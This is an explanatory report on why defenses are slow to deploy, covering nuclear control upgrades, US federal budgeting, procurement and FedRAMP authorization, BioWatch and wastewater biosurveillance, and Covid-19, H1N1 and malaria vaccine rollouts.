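The TCAS case is more mixed. Agreeing on a worldwide standard took years, but some of that delay was unavoidable because two aircraft need compatible instructions. Regulators then took another three years to require the standard and gave owners four more to comply. A shorter deadline would have helped, but without any deadline, many airlines would probably have kept version 7.0 until they replaced the aircraft.

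Regulation accounts for the largest share of the delay in nuclear plants. The NRC's review took only two of the ten years between Duke's decision and the last installation at Oconee, but the NRC's requirements also partly led to the withdrawn application of 2006. Plant owners can lengthen a review too. The 30 supplements for Limerick suggest that the owner was still supplying missing information long after it applied.

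Review times also leave out the plants that never applied. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents plant owners, blames the NRC's "outdated and unwieldy" regulations for discouraging upgrades. Its article *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades* says the 2018 guidance alone took over three years and more than 50 public meetings. Owners also had to consider nine-figure costs and long shutdowns for equipment that would produce no extra electricity. The NRC (2026) itself acknowledged that much of the US fleet still relied on analog controls when it approved the Limerick project, almost 16 years after Oconee's approval.

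## Government budgets, procurement and security authorization

A US agency that wants new security software usually needs money from Congress, a contract with a supplier and a security approval before its staff can use it. Getting any one of these can take longer than installing the software.

### From request to use

A federal agency that decides it needs software to detect intruders on its network can wait two years or more for the money. Agencies start planning a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins on October 1, and they send their requests to the White House about a year before it begins. An agency that noticed the need in October 2025 had just missed the requests for fiscal 2027, so it would get the money through the regular budget in October 2027 at the earliest. Congress often approves funding late, and the temporary funding it passes in the meantime generally doesn't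 allow new programs. The agency can avoid this wait only if it has money to spare or gives up something else.

The agency then publishes a solicitation, compares the offers and awards a contract. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, looked at 129 weapons-related contracts in 2018 and found that this process took from less than a month to more than four years. Software is usually simpler to buy than weapons, but the purchasing rules fit some of it badly. In GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), 15 of 24 agencies said outdated rules had impeded their purchases of cloud services, which run on a supplier's computers. The rules don't define cloud computing, and officials found them hard to apply to a service whose bill changes with use.

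Most contracts draw no protest, but a losing bidder can file one with the Government Accountability Office, which has 100 days to decide. A prompt protest normally stops work on the contract until it does. Lawsuits have no such deadline. The Pentagon asked for bids on a large cloud computing contract called JEDI in July 2018 and chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, a judge halted the work, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. It awarded replacement contracts to four companies in December 2022, more than four years after the first request. Other purchases are never completed, as when the Department of Homeland Security cancelled an upgrade to its BioWatch germ detectors in 2014.

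The software also needs security approval. For cloud services this usually involves FedRAMP, a program that reviews a service once so that many agencies can use it. FedRAMP (2025) wrote that the process could be expected to take two to three years for a new service entering it in late 2024. Finally, the agency's staff have to connect the software to their systems and learn to use it.

| Step | Typical time | What it has to wait for |
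|---|---|---|
| Budget | 1–2 years | The annual calendar |
| Solicitation and award | Under a month to several years | Money |
| Protest, if there is one | Up to 100 days at GAO, longer in court | The award |
| Security approval of a cloud service | 2–3 years before the recent reforms | A sponsoring agency, on the older route |
| Integration | Weeks to years | The contract and the approval |

Running security approval alongside the budget and the contract can greatly shorten adoption. If the budget takes 24 months, the contract 8, a protest 3, the approval 30 and integration 4, the steps take 69 months in sequence. They take 39 if the approval starts at the same time as the budget request, and halving the approval time would then save nothing because the approval would already finish before the contract is settled. If the agency already has the money and a contract, only approval and integration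 remain, which take 34 months, and halving the approval time saves 15.

Some agencies have lengthened the wait by treating FedRAMP certification as a condition for bidding. According to *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026), the Department of Veterans Affairs clarified in July 2026 that a supplier can win a contract without it.

### Old systems and the money to replace them

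New defenses often have to protect very old systems. GAO's *Information Technology* (2019) reviewed 65 legacy systems identified by agencies and listed the 10 most in need of replacement, which were 8 to 51 years old. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) reviewed 69 and listed the 11 most in need of replacement, which were 23 to 60 years old. Seven of the 11 had known vulnerabilities, and some of those in the Environmental Protection Agency's system could be removed only by replacing the system.

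An old system can run on newer hardware. The Education Department's 46-year-old system on the 2019 list ran on three-year-old hardware, but its programs were in COBOL, a language that fewer and fewer people know.

By February 2025, agencies had finished three of the ten replacements on the 2019 list. According to FedScoop, these were at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Defense Department. That pace implies a half-life of about 11 years, though three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Agencies expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more. They had no date for the last one.

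GAO stresses that agencies need complete plans, with milestones, a description of the work and a decision on what happens to the old system. In 2019, only the Defense and Interior departments had them. Defense finished its replacement, but Interior's system was on the list again in 2025, with completion planned for August 2027. The other two agencies that finished had incomplete plans in 2019. These ten cases provide little evidence that a complete plan helps, although it may.

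Money is probably a bigger obstacle. When GAO followed up in 2021, agencies with incomplete plans mostly blamed a lack of resources, including budget and leadership, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2021). Agencies spend over $100 billion a year on IT, about 80% of it on running and maintaining existing systems, the same share as in 2019. That 80% includes modern systems, so it isn't a measure of waste, but it leaves only about a fifth for anything new.

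Replacing a system also means paying for two at once. Suppose an old system costs $10 million a year to run, and a replacement costs $30 million to build over three years and $6 million a year to run. The agency has to find $20 million a year during construction, twice what it usually spends on the system. It then saves $4 million a year and needs seven and a half years to recover the construction cost. Each official who has to balance that year's budget can easily decide to keep the old system for another year.

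The UK has much the same problem. The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that departments were using at least 228 legacy systems and that the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. About half had no fully funded plan to fix or replace them. Independent reviewers had examined 58 critical systems and found significant gaps in their defenses. One in three government cybersecurity jobs was vacant or filled by temporary staff.

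The *State of Digital Government Review*, which the UK government published the same month, estimated that 28% of central government systems were legacy in 2024, up from 26% in 2023. GAO's lists can't show such a trend because they include only the worst cases. Better counting could explain part of the rise, but the estimates give no sign that departments were replacing old systems faster than others became outdated.

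### Authorization to operate and FedRAMP

In an authorization to operate, a senior official formally accepts the risk of running a system. Staff first rate the harm a breach could do as low, moderate or high. They choose matching security measures from a standard catalog, put them in place and have someone test them. The official then reads the results and decides whether to approve the system. Approvals have traditionally lasted about three years, with further reviews for major changes.

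The government set up FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to repeat this work for the same cloud service. Under the older route, Rev5, a supplier has to find an agency sponsor, document up to several hundred security measures and pay an outside firm to check them. The agency approves the service for its own use, and FedRAMP then does a final review.

In late 2024, nearly 90 services were waiting for FedRAMP's final review, and FedRAMP planned to complete 50 in the fiscal year. At that rate, the last service in the queue would wait about 1.8 years. This is consistent with FedRAMP's own account that the final stage took over a year and sometimes almost two.

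FedRAMP then moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog and narrowed what the final review covered. By July 2025 it had authorized more than 100 services in six months, and fewer than 15 were waiting, according to FedRAMP (2025). At that pace, a queue of 15 clears in about four weeks, and the reported review time was under five weeks. In December, FedRAMP (2025) was still under its 30-day target.

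The General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which houses FedRAMP, announced that it had cut authorization time from over a year to about five weeks, and credited its FedRAMP 20x reform. This is misleading because 20x had approved only four pilot products by then, while more than 100 others had come through the old route. The five weeks also covers only the final review. If the whole process took 30 months, including 12 in final review, cutting the review to one month would still leave a 19-month process.

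#### What 20x changed

FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, replaces much of the written documentation with "key security indicators", measurable results that a supplier's systems can report automatically. For example, instead of describing its login policy, a supplier might provide data showing that every account uses multi-factor authentication. Suppliers also don't need an agency to sponsor them.

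The first pilot approvals came within four months. In its first two rounds, FedRAMP initially approved 12 of 26 submissions at the low level and 8 of 14 at the moderate level. FedRAMP had expected to open the route to everyone by March 2026, but a government shutdown delayed the second pilot, and FedRAMP released the final rules only in June.

Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that the first entry-level certification came more than 17 months after the announcement. The AI company Perplexity received the first full certification at roughly the old moderate level around the start of November 2026. Nearly 100 products had begun the process by then. Too few have finished to establish a typical time, so the faster final review on the old route is still the best-supported improvement.

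#### The Pentagon's new framework

In September 2025, the Defense Department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its Risk Management Framework. Under the old framework, each system went through seven steps, from preparation to monitoring, and officials complained of long checklists and manual paperwork that described a system on only one day. The new one has five phases: design, build, test, onboarding and operations. Security staff are supposed to take part from the design phase, and automated monitoring is supposed to keep an approval current without a full review every few years.

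It also encourages offices to accept one another's test results. This could save more time than the new phases, because a tool that works in one command may otherwise need another full assessment in the next. But the Pentagon has promoted such sharing for many years, and the official who signs still takes the blame if something goes wrong.

### What FedRAMP gave up for speed

FedRAMP once tried to remove as much risk as possible before approving a service, but it now mainly checks that agencies have enough information to judge the risk themselves. GSA confirmed to ProPublica that FedRAMP is no longer responsible for judging whether a service is safe enough to use. The program has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. People who have worked for it described it as little more than a rubber stamp.

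The risk is that nobody else will check suppliers' security thoroughly. Agencies often lack the staff for a full review, and the outside assessors work for the companies they assess. GAO has also warned that gaps in agencies' monitoring of cloud services could delay the discovery of break-ins. The new entry level, Class A, requires even less review. According to FedRAMP (2026), a supplier can qualify with an ordinary commercial security audit and has 12 months after gaining a federal customer to begin moving to a higher class.

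ProPublica's main example is GCC High, a set of Microsoft services for sensitive government data. FedRAMP began reviewing it in April 2020 and asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted. It ended the talks in October 2023 without getting the diagrams it wanted. Its staff had spent 480 hours on the review, about 12 weeks of work for one person.

A second team restarted the review in 2024, finished reviewing only two of the many services and reported a "lack of confidence" in judging the product's security. FedRAMP still authorized the product in December 2024, with conditions, largely because several agencies already depended on it. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and stands by the product.

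The decision came before 20x, so it isn't evidence that 20x lowered standards. If anything, it shows how little protection a slow review gives. Agencies could use GCC High during the review, and by the time FedRAMP reached a conclusion, refusing authorization had become too disruptive. A shorter review with a firm deadline for missing documents might have forced a decision while few agencies were using GCC High.

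Slow reviews also delayed improvements to products that agencies already had. In 2023 the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, said approval of a significant change often took 4 to 12 months. FedRAMP has begun letting suppliers notify agencies of such changes instead of seeking approval first, which should help new security features reach government users sooner. It has also tightened some requirements, including new patching rules that become mandatory on December 7, 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026).

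The narrower review looks like a reasonable tradeoff for ordinary services, since the old one mostly kept products waiting. The narrower review is harder to defend for services that hold the most sensitive data, because few agencies could do the work that FedRAMP's reviewers no longer do.

### A fast purchase and the route for AI tools

On August 6, 2025, GSA announced that federal agencies could each have OpenAI's ChatGPT for a year for $1. On September 9, 34 days later, the Department of Health and Human Services told all its employees that they could use it. The full process took longer, since OpenAI and GSA must have been negotiating before the announcement.

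The department avoided almost every slow step. At a price of $1, it didn't need a new budget request, and GSA had already arranged the contract. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, so there was little to install. The department also issued its own authorization to operate without waiting for FedRAMP, which had put ChatGPT on its priority list only a week earlier, according to FedRAMP's log. The department's leaders wanted ChatGPT, which must have helped. But the $1 price was a one-year introductory offer, so the department had only postponed the budget question.

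GSA has made similar arrangements with other suppliers under a program called OneGov. By January 2026, it had negotiated discounts with 19 software and cloud companies. Each deal can spare agencies much of the work of negotiating their own. That matters at least as much as faster security approval, because an agency can't use an approved product if it can't buy it.

AI products seem to be getting FedRAMP certification faster in 2026. Besides Perplexity's full certification, ChatGPT has a pilot certification at the moderate level and Google's Gemini for Government has one at the low level. ChatGPT received its certification within 14 months of joining the priority list, compared with the two to three years that providers of new cloud services used to expect. But FedRAMP gave AI services priority, so a small security company can't count on the same treatment.

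Most of these products are also assistants that answer questions and draft text. An AI tool that patches servers would need permission to change them, and a mistake could take a payment system offline. Officials will probably want to test such a tool for longer than an assistant. It may not work at all on a 50-year-old COBOL system.

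## Biosurveillance from BioWatch to wastewater and metagenomic sequencing

Biosurveillance means watching for signs of disease so that health officials can act early. Most of it depends on doctors and laboratories reporting cases, so it can't start until people feel ill enough to seek care. Testing air or sewage for germs' genetic material can sometimes reveal a threat sooner. In the US, BioWatch samples the air in big cities, and a separate network tests wastewater at about 1,300 sites. Both mainly test for germs chosen in advance. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, could also find a germ that nobody was looking for.

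### BioWatch

In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the US and killed five. President George W. Bush announced BioWatch in the 2003 State of the Union address, and within 80 days the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had put air collectors in 20 metropolitan areas. It moved this fast by adapting equipment already in use for other air monitoring. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) describes the steps:

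1. A collector draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours.
2. A worker picks up the filter and takes it to a public health laboratory, which takes up to 4 hours.
3. The laboratory spends up to 8 hours testing it with PCR, a method that doubles a chosen stretch of DNA again and again until there is enough to detect. A positive result leads to further tests for other parts of the same germ's DNA.
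4. If those are positive too, a local committee of health officials and emergency responders decides with DHS whether the public is in danger.

The first three steps take about 12 hours if the germ reaches the filter just before pickup, and 36 if it arrives just after a new filter goes in. The committee's discussions take additional time.

PCR finds only the germs it is set up to find. According to The Independent, DHS's inspector general found that BioWatch could detect six of 14 known threat agents.

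#### Alarms without attacks

From 2003 through 2014, BioWatch laboratories declared 149 positive results that called for a decision, and officials linked none of them to an attack or a threat to public health. Some came from germs that live naturally in parts of the US, so the tests may have correctly identified what was on the filters. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that repeated false alarms had led to tense deliberations among officials.

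With 600 collectors each producing one filter a day, 12 of these alarms a year is only about one per 18,000 filters, but attacks are much rarer. If a detectable attack happened once in 50 years and BioWatch never missed one, only about one alarm in 600 would be real. A committee that knows this will sensibly wait for more evidence, such as patients with matching symptoms, and lose much of the time the system was meant to save.

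#### Installed but unproven

DHS officials said BioWatch could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. GAO found that DHS had never worked out how sensitive the system needed to be to do that, so its test results could not establish whether this was true. Because DHS could not release live anthrax in a city, it tested equipment in chambers, used harmless substitutes and ran computer models, but it didn't combine the results into an estimate for the whole system. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had concluded in 2011 that the rapid installation left too little time for testing.

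GAO advised DHS not to upgrade BioWatch until DHS knew what the existing system could do, and later closed that recommendation as not implemented. Nobody has therefore shown that BioWatch's deployment lag is over, and the 80 days cover only the first installation.

Basic upkeep was a problem too. WaterISAC's *Biological Threat Agent Detection System Gaps Leave U.S. at Risk* (2021), a summary for water utilities of the inspector general's audit, reports that 906 air samples were not collected because the collection devices had lost power, in some cases because they were unplugged. The equipment was in only 22 states.

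#### The replacements

DHS started work in 2003 on a third generation of BioWatch, a "laboratory in a box" that would test the air automatically every four to six hours. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2012) found that DHS approved the purchase in 2009 without fully completing the early steps meant to justify the need for it. Two companies won contracts for the first round of tests, but one failed to meet a requirement and did not finish. DHS cancelled the project in April 2014 after deciding that the advantages did not justify the cost of switching. In 2018 it dropped another upgrade, which it judged neither feasible nor affordable.

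The next attempt, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), was meant to combine sensors that react to biological particles with software that learns what is normal for a place. It was supposed to return a result in four to nine hours, according to Defense Daily. But pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can give off the same kind of signal as a threat agent, and GAO's *Biodefense* notes that nobody had developed such software for detecting germs in a city. Defense Daily's *DHS Hopes To Issue RFP For Next-Generation Biodetection System In FY ’22* reported that officials hoped in 2021 to have BD21 in place as early as fiscal 2025. DHS later paused the program to reassess what the system needed to do, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

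BioWatch therefore works much as it did in 2003. DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*, a grant notice from April, still describes 24-hour filters that workers collect by hand. *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026) reports that the office that ran BioWatch no longer exists and that DHS has spread its work among other agencies. The fiscal 2027 budget request would fund BioWatch through CISA, according to AFCEA, an association for defense and security professionals.

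BioWatch struggled mainly because the technology wasn't ready and DHS kept trying to buy better equipment without first defining how good it had to be. Lack of money doesn't explain this record very well, since the program had nearly $87 million in fiscal 2015, or about $145,000 per collector. A biodefense commission quoted in HSToday's *DHS BioWatch Can and Should Be Replaced Within Months, Report Urges* thought sick people arriving at hospitals would probably raise the alarm before BioWatch did.

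### Wastewater monitoring

Infected people shed many viruses into the sewers, whether or not they feel ill or see a doctor. Researchers tracked polio this way long before COVID-19, because most people with polio have no symptoms. Israel found the virus in its sewage in 2013, gave children an additional oral vaccine and had no cases of paralysis. When polio reappeared in New York State in 2022, sewage tests showed how far it had spread. David Larsen, an epidemiologist who works with the state, says in The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026) that nobody would have known this otherwise.

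The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched its National Wastewater Surveillance System in September 2020. Plant operators take samples of incoming sewage, usually by mixing portions collected over time. A laboratory then measures the amount of each virus, mostly with PCR, and uploads the result to CDC.

#### Growth and gaps

The system grew from 295 sites in 2020 to 1,967 in 2023, then shrank to 1,871 in 2024, according to *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026). By June 2026 there were about 1,300 sites, covering some 144 million people. Part of the drop since 2024 may come from a difference in counting, since the earlier figures include sites that reported for only part of a year. The share of the population covered fell much less, from about 45% in 2024 to about 42%,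 so most of the sites that left probably served small populations.

Coverage is uneven. Metropolitan counties make up 39% of all US counties but about 60% of those in the network. In June 2026, California had 80 sites reporting to CDC, while Louisiana and Mississippi each had fewer than five. The network does not cover homes with septic tanks.

Once the network existed, CDC could quickly add tests for new germs. When bird flu broke out in dairy cattle in 2024, the number of sites testing for that type of influenza rose from 25 to 551 within a year. The operators were already taking samples and the laboratories already had the machines, so the laboratories mainly needed a new PCR test. BioWatch also reused existing equipment, but the wastewater laboratories could learn how to interpret their results by comparing them with data from thousands of real patients.

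#### How much warning it gives

How far wastewater data run ahead of other data depends on the comparison. In *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in Wastewater Tracks Community Infection Dynamics*, Peccia, Zulli and colleagues (2020) tracked the coronavirus in sewage sludge in New Haven, Connecticut. Virus levels led positive tests by six to eight days when the tests were counted by the date officials reported them, but by only zero to two days when they were counted by the date patients gave their samples. Virus levels led hospital admissions by one to four days.

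Those leads count from the day the sludge was sampled. In the national system, the median time between sampling and uploading the result was 7 days in 2023 and 2024, down from 14 in 2022. A week is long enough to use up the lead over hospital admissions. For a common virus like influenza, wastewater is probably more useful for measuring how widely the virus has spread than for early warning, particularly now that fewer people get tested.

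The warning can be much longer for something doctors are not looking for. Marc Johnson, a virologist at the University of Missouri, told The Sick Times that after the coronavirus variant BA.3.2 reached the US in late 2025, researchers found it in the sewage of about 20 states before anyone found it in a patient.

Data sharing takes up more of that week than laboratory work does. Laboratories typically finish testing two or three days after collection, and the results then take another four days to reach CDC. Most health departments still uploaded their results by hand, and only ten had automated uploads by the end of 2024.

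#### Temporary money

Congress paid for the system with emergency funds. The American Society for Microbiology wrote that CDC had invested more than $500 million of this money and would have none left for the program after September 30, 2026. The society asked for at least $120 million in the 2027 budget, which is about $92,000 per site, or 83 cents for each person covered. A House draft encouraged CDC to continue the work but did not specify an amount.

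Testing continued after that date because many states had stretched earlier grants. Ohio has money until July 2029, but Massachusetts and Utah only until July 2027. The sites that CDC pays for directly were at greater risk of interruption, because CDC's contract with the health company Verily was due to run out in mid-September. CDC awarded Verily a new contract on September 28. CDC's *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026) warned in October of a brief gap in data from about 200 sites while testing restarted.

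Something similar happened in 2023, when CDC replaced its contractor, Biobot, with Verily, and Biobot protested to GAO. Becker's Hospital Review's *Detecting COVID-19 gets murkier ahead of winter months* reports that a quarter of CDC-sponsored sites shut down in the meantime, just before winter. An emergency can get a defense such as wastewater monitoring built in a few years, but it doesn't guarantee the money to keep it running.

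### Metagenomic sequencing

PCR cannot find a virus that nobody has described, because a laboratory must know part of the virus's genetic sequence to design the test. In metagenomic sequencing, the laboratory extracts all the genetic material from a sample and reads millions or billions of short fragments, which software then compares with databases of known organisms. A new virus may show up because it partly resembles a known one, or because its fragments become more common every week, as one would expect of something spreading. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposed monitoring waterways and wastewater in this way.

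Most sequencing in the national wastewater system, by contrast, targets the coronavirus. In 2023 and 2024, about half of the sites supplied coronavirus sequences, from more than 86,000 samples. This sequencing can reveal a new variant but would miss an unrelated virus in the same sewage.

The difficulty is that nearly all the fragments come from harmless organisms, mostly bacteria. If a laboratory reads N fragments and a share a of them comes from the virus, it can expect to see

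N × a

fragments of the virus. Suppose that when one person in 1,000 has recently caught a new virus, it accounts for one fragment in 100 million. Reading a billion fragments would then turn up about ten. When only one person in 10,000 has caught it, the laboratory can expect one, and has a 37% chance of seeing none at all. These shares are invented, and the real ones vary greatly between viruses. Those that infect the gut usually reach the sewers in larger amounts than those that infect the lungs.

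A laboratory can find smaller outbreaks by sequencing more fragments, but sequencing ten times as many costs nearly ten times as much. It can also sequence patient samples, which contain far more of the virus but cover only people already in care. Guy's and St Thomas', a hospital trust in London, has done this for patients with severe respiratory infections, and the British government announced plans in late 2024 to extend it to other hospitals.

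### How the delays add up

An outbreak keeps growing while a sample is on its way to a decision. If the number of infections doubles every d days and the whole process takes D days, infections grow by a factor of

2^(D/d)

between the time when a sample could first have revealed the outbreak and the time when officials hear about it.

The first column of figures below uses the typical delays of the US wastewater system. With two evenly spaced samples a week, the average wait for the next sample is 1.75 days. CDC asks laboratories to upload each week's results by the following Wednesday night, checks them on Thursday and publishes them on Friday. At best, results from a Saturday sample appear 6 days later and those from a Sunday sample 12 days later, for an average of 9. The second column assumes that sequencing for an unknown virus takes four days longer than PCR. The third assumes daily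 samples, quicker sequencing, automatic uploads and a review within a day.

| Step | PCR, current routine | Sequencing, current routine | Sequencing, faster routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next sample | 1.75 days | 1.75 days | 0.5 days |
| Transport and laboratory work | 3 days | 7 days | 3 days |
| Uploading the result | 4 days | 4 days | 0 days |
| Review and release | 2 days | 2 days | 1 day |
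| **Total** | 10.75 days | 14.75 days | 4.5 days |
| Growth if infections double every 3 days | 12 times | 30 times | 2.8 times |

Under the current routine, an outbreak of 1,000 infections would grow to about 30,000 before officials heard of a new virus, compared with 2,800 under the faster routine. If the outbreak doubled only once a week, the figures would be about 4,300 and 1,600, so the faster routine would make much less difference.

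The first two columns show when results become public. A health department with its own laboratory can see them several days earlier, but a result that misses the Wednesday deadline may wait another week. The weekly schedule also limits the benefit of any single improvement. Uploading results four days sooner does not make them public any earlier if CDC still publishes them on the same Friday.

The same formula can compare the benefits of speed and sensitivity. If the virus's share of the fragments rises in proportion to infections, reading ten times as many fragments reveals an outbreak when it is a tenth of the size, which is about 10 days earlier if infections double every three days. The faster routine in the table also saves about 10 days, without extra sequencing per sample. Daily sampling would raise costs, but automatic uploads and quicker reviews are probably much cheaper than ten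 times the sequencing.

### Deciding what to do with a warning

Polio monitoring works partly because health officials know what to do when they find the virus. They can offer a vaccine in the neighborhoods that the sewer serves. Officials have much more to decide after a positive BioWatch filter. GAO pointed out that the benefit of faster detection depends on how quickly people respond, which DHS mostly doesn't control. The National Academies wanted BioWatch better connected to other disease monitoring, so that local officials would have the information to choose a response.

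CDC sorts wastewater results for common respiratory viruses into five levels, from very low to very high. It links these levels to advice on how people can protect themselves, but no level automatically triggers action by hospitals or cities. That may be reasonable for influenza, which doctors already know how to handle.

An unknown virus found by sequencing would be the hardest case. Officials would have a piece of genetic code but no patients, no test and no idea whether the virus made anyone ill, and the outbreak could double many times before a vaccine was ready. They could use the code to design a PCR test within days and run it on stored sewage, new samples from other cities and hospital patients with unexplained illness. These steps cost little, so health agencies could agree in advance to take them after any credible signal, and reserve closures and evacuations for signals confirmed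 by patients or repeated samples. Even a system whose alarms were as rarely right as those of BioWatch might then be useful, if a false alarm led only to a few days of laboratory work.

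## Vaccines: from design to doses given

Researchers have to design a vaccine, companies have to test it and win approval, factories have to make it, and health workers have to give it to people. These four stages can overlap, and a delay in any of them can hold up the rest. Strictly speaking, deployment lag starts when trials show that the vaccine works, because until then nobody knows whether there is a defense to deploy. But an epidemic also spreads before that point, both before it is detected and while the vaccine is being designed and tested.

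### Covid-19

Scientists in China published the new coronavirus's genetic sequence on January 11, 2020. Two days later, Moderna and US government researchers had settled on a vaccine design. The vaccine used mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, to get the body's cells to produce a piece of the virus, so the researchers needed only the sequence to design it. The first volunteer got a dose on March 16. Large trials of this vaccine and a similar one from Pfizer and BioNTech both began on July 27. Britain authorized the Pfizer vaccine on December 2, 326 days after the sequence came out, and health workers began giving it to the public six days later.

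*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that Covid vaccines of all kinds prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first twelve months of use. Its model covers 185 countries and territories, but not China. The estimate falls to 14.4 million if the model uses officially reported Covid deaths instead of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. Both estimates assume that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. They would probably have taken more precautions, so the true number may be lower.

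By the end of that year, 69% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with 30% in lower-middle-income countries and 3.6% in low-income ones. COVAX, an international program for sharing vaccines, had aimed for 20% in the poorer countries it supplied. Watson and colleagues estimate that meeting this target would have prevented about 157,000 deaths, and that meeting the World Health Organization's (WHO) target of 40% in every country would have prevented about 599,000. In low-income countries, reaching 40% would have more than doubled the number of lives saved by vaccination.

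Both targets were far below what rich countries achieved, so these figures leave out much of the harm from unequal supply. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* modelled 20 poorer countries in the first months of vaccination and estimated that more than half of their deaths would have been avoided if they had vaccinated at the daily rate of rich countries. If they had received the same number of doses as they did, but as early as rich countries, 6% to 50% of deaths would have been prevented, depending on the country.

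Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and some companies failed to deliver what they had promised COVAX. Some doses arrived shortly before they expired. By the end of June 2022, Africa had received 625 million doses, 40% of what it needed to vaccinate 70% of people, according to figures quoted in *COVID-19 Vaccines*. Limited clinic capacity and low public trust also held back vaccination, so more doses alone would not have closed the whole gap.

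### H1N1 influenza in the United States

US laboratories first detected H1N1, a new influenza virus, on April 15, 2009, and WHO declared a pandemic on June 11. Companies already made a new flu vaccine every year by growing the virus in chicken eggs. US regulators treated the H1N1 vaccine as a change of strain in an existing product, so they required only small trials. They approved four versions on September 15.

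Most of the delay occurred in manufacturing. The vaccine virus grew poorly in eggs at first, and filling vials and syringes also slowed production. GAO's *Influenza Pandemic* (2011) reports that over the summer, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told states and the public to expect 120 to 160 million doses in October, but fewer than 17 million shipped that month.

New cases peaked in late October, at an estimated 6.2 to 9.2 million a week. By the time the vaccine became widely available in late December, weekly cases had fallen by 92%. Totals calculated from GAO's weekly figures show that by mid-November, 70% to 76% of the cases between mid-October and the end of January had occurred, but only 30% of the doses for that period had shipped. Total shipments reached 119 million, roughly the low end of the October forecast, on January 29.

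Demand had faded by then. About half of adults were willing to get vaccinated when the virus began to spread, but only about 23% did. In Fulton County, Georgia, officials cancelled school clinics because they had no vaccine, and by the time it arrived, parents had lost interest.

The government had prepared quite well. It had paid two manufacturers to upgrade their factories, which doubled their capacity for H1N1 vaccine, and it bought every dose for the US market. Deliveries went fairly smoothly because a company that already distributed childhood vaccines handled them. But these measures couldn't make the virus grow faster in eggs. Better forecasts would at least have stopped local officials from planning clinics around doses that didn't exist. HHS's forecasts improved in November, after it placed staff in the factories and made the companies report their schedules in a standard way.

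### RTS,S against malaria

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Researchers at a company that later became part of GSK create RTS,S |
| May 2009 | The final-stage trial begins in Africa |
| April 2015 | Researchers publish the final results |
| July 2015 | The European Medicines Agency gives a favorable opinion |
| October 2015 | WHO's advisers call for pilot programs before wider use |
| April 2019 | Pilots begin in Malawi and Ghana, with Kenya following in September |
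| October 2021 | WHO recommends the vaccine for children in areas with substantial malaria |
| January 2024 | Cameroon becomes the first country outside the pilots to add it to routine vaccination |

The final trial enrolled about 15,500 infants and young children in seven countries. Among those who were at least five months old at the first dose, four doses cut malaria cases by 36% over about four years. Four doses also cut severe malaria by 32%, but three doses had almost no effect on it over the whole trial. The fourth dose came a year and a half after the third, at an age when few children have a routine clinic visit. Meningitis was a worry too, with 21 cases among the older vaccinated children and one in a comparison group half the size.

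WHO's advisers therefore had good reasons to ask whether ordinary clinics could deliver all four doses and whether the meningitis cases were a coincidence. The pilots found no link to meningitis, and deaths from all causes except injury fell by 13% among children of eligible age in the areas that offered the vaccine.

But WHO made its recommendation after only two and a half years of pilots, while routine use outside them began eight and a half years after the European opinion. The first pilot dose came three and a half years after the advisers' request, while WHO raised money, chose countries and obtained approvals. Cameroon's rollout began two and a quarter years after the recommendation. Malaria was killing more than 400,000 young children in Africa each year, so starting the same pilots sooner could have saved many lives without weakening the evidence.

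Supply was also short. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, had secured 18 million doses for 2023 to 2025, enough for 4.5 million children at four doses each. Forecasts put demand at 40 to 60 million doses a year by 2026. GSK had little reason to build a larger factory before anyone had promised to buy the vaccine. Until August 2021, two months before WHO recommended the vaccine, there was no financing deal to keep its main ingredient in production while WHO decided.

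### What made the Covid-19 vaccines faster

The two-day design relied on many years of earlier work. In 2005, researchers published a way to alter mRNA so that it caused less inflammation. Others studied MERS, a related coronavirus, and worked out how to hold its spike protein in the shape a vaccine needs.

Companies also ran stages in parallel. A vaccine normally goes through a small safety trial, a medium-sized trial to choose the dose and a large trial to test whether it prevents disease. The maker studies the results of each trial before paying for the next one. In 2020 the trials overlapped, regulators reviewed data as they arrived, and factories made doses before the results were in, though companies would have had to throw them away if the trials had failed. If trials take ten months and building up production takes eight, starting both at once saves eight months.

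Building a factory before the results are in ("at risk") makes sense if

p × m × V > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the chance that the vaccine works, m the number of months saved, V the value of having the vaccine a month earlier and C the money lost if it fails. With a 20% chance of success, six months saved and $1 billion at stake, each month has to be worth at least $670 million. Covid-19 cost the world economy far more than that. A company receives only a small part of this value, however, so governments had to take on much of the risk.

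In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses once regulators had authorized the vaccine. It also paid for much of Moderna's development and testing. These deals increased the total supply, but they also gave rich countries earlier access to doses. *COVID-19 Vaccines* argues that COVAX could have prevented hoarding by investing earlier in research and development. That would probably have helped, but COVAX had little cash in mid-2020, and contracts could not have stopped governments from restricting exports.

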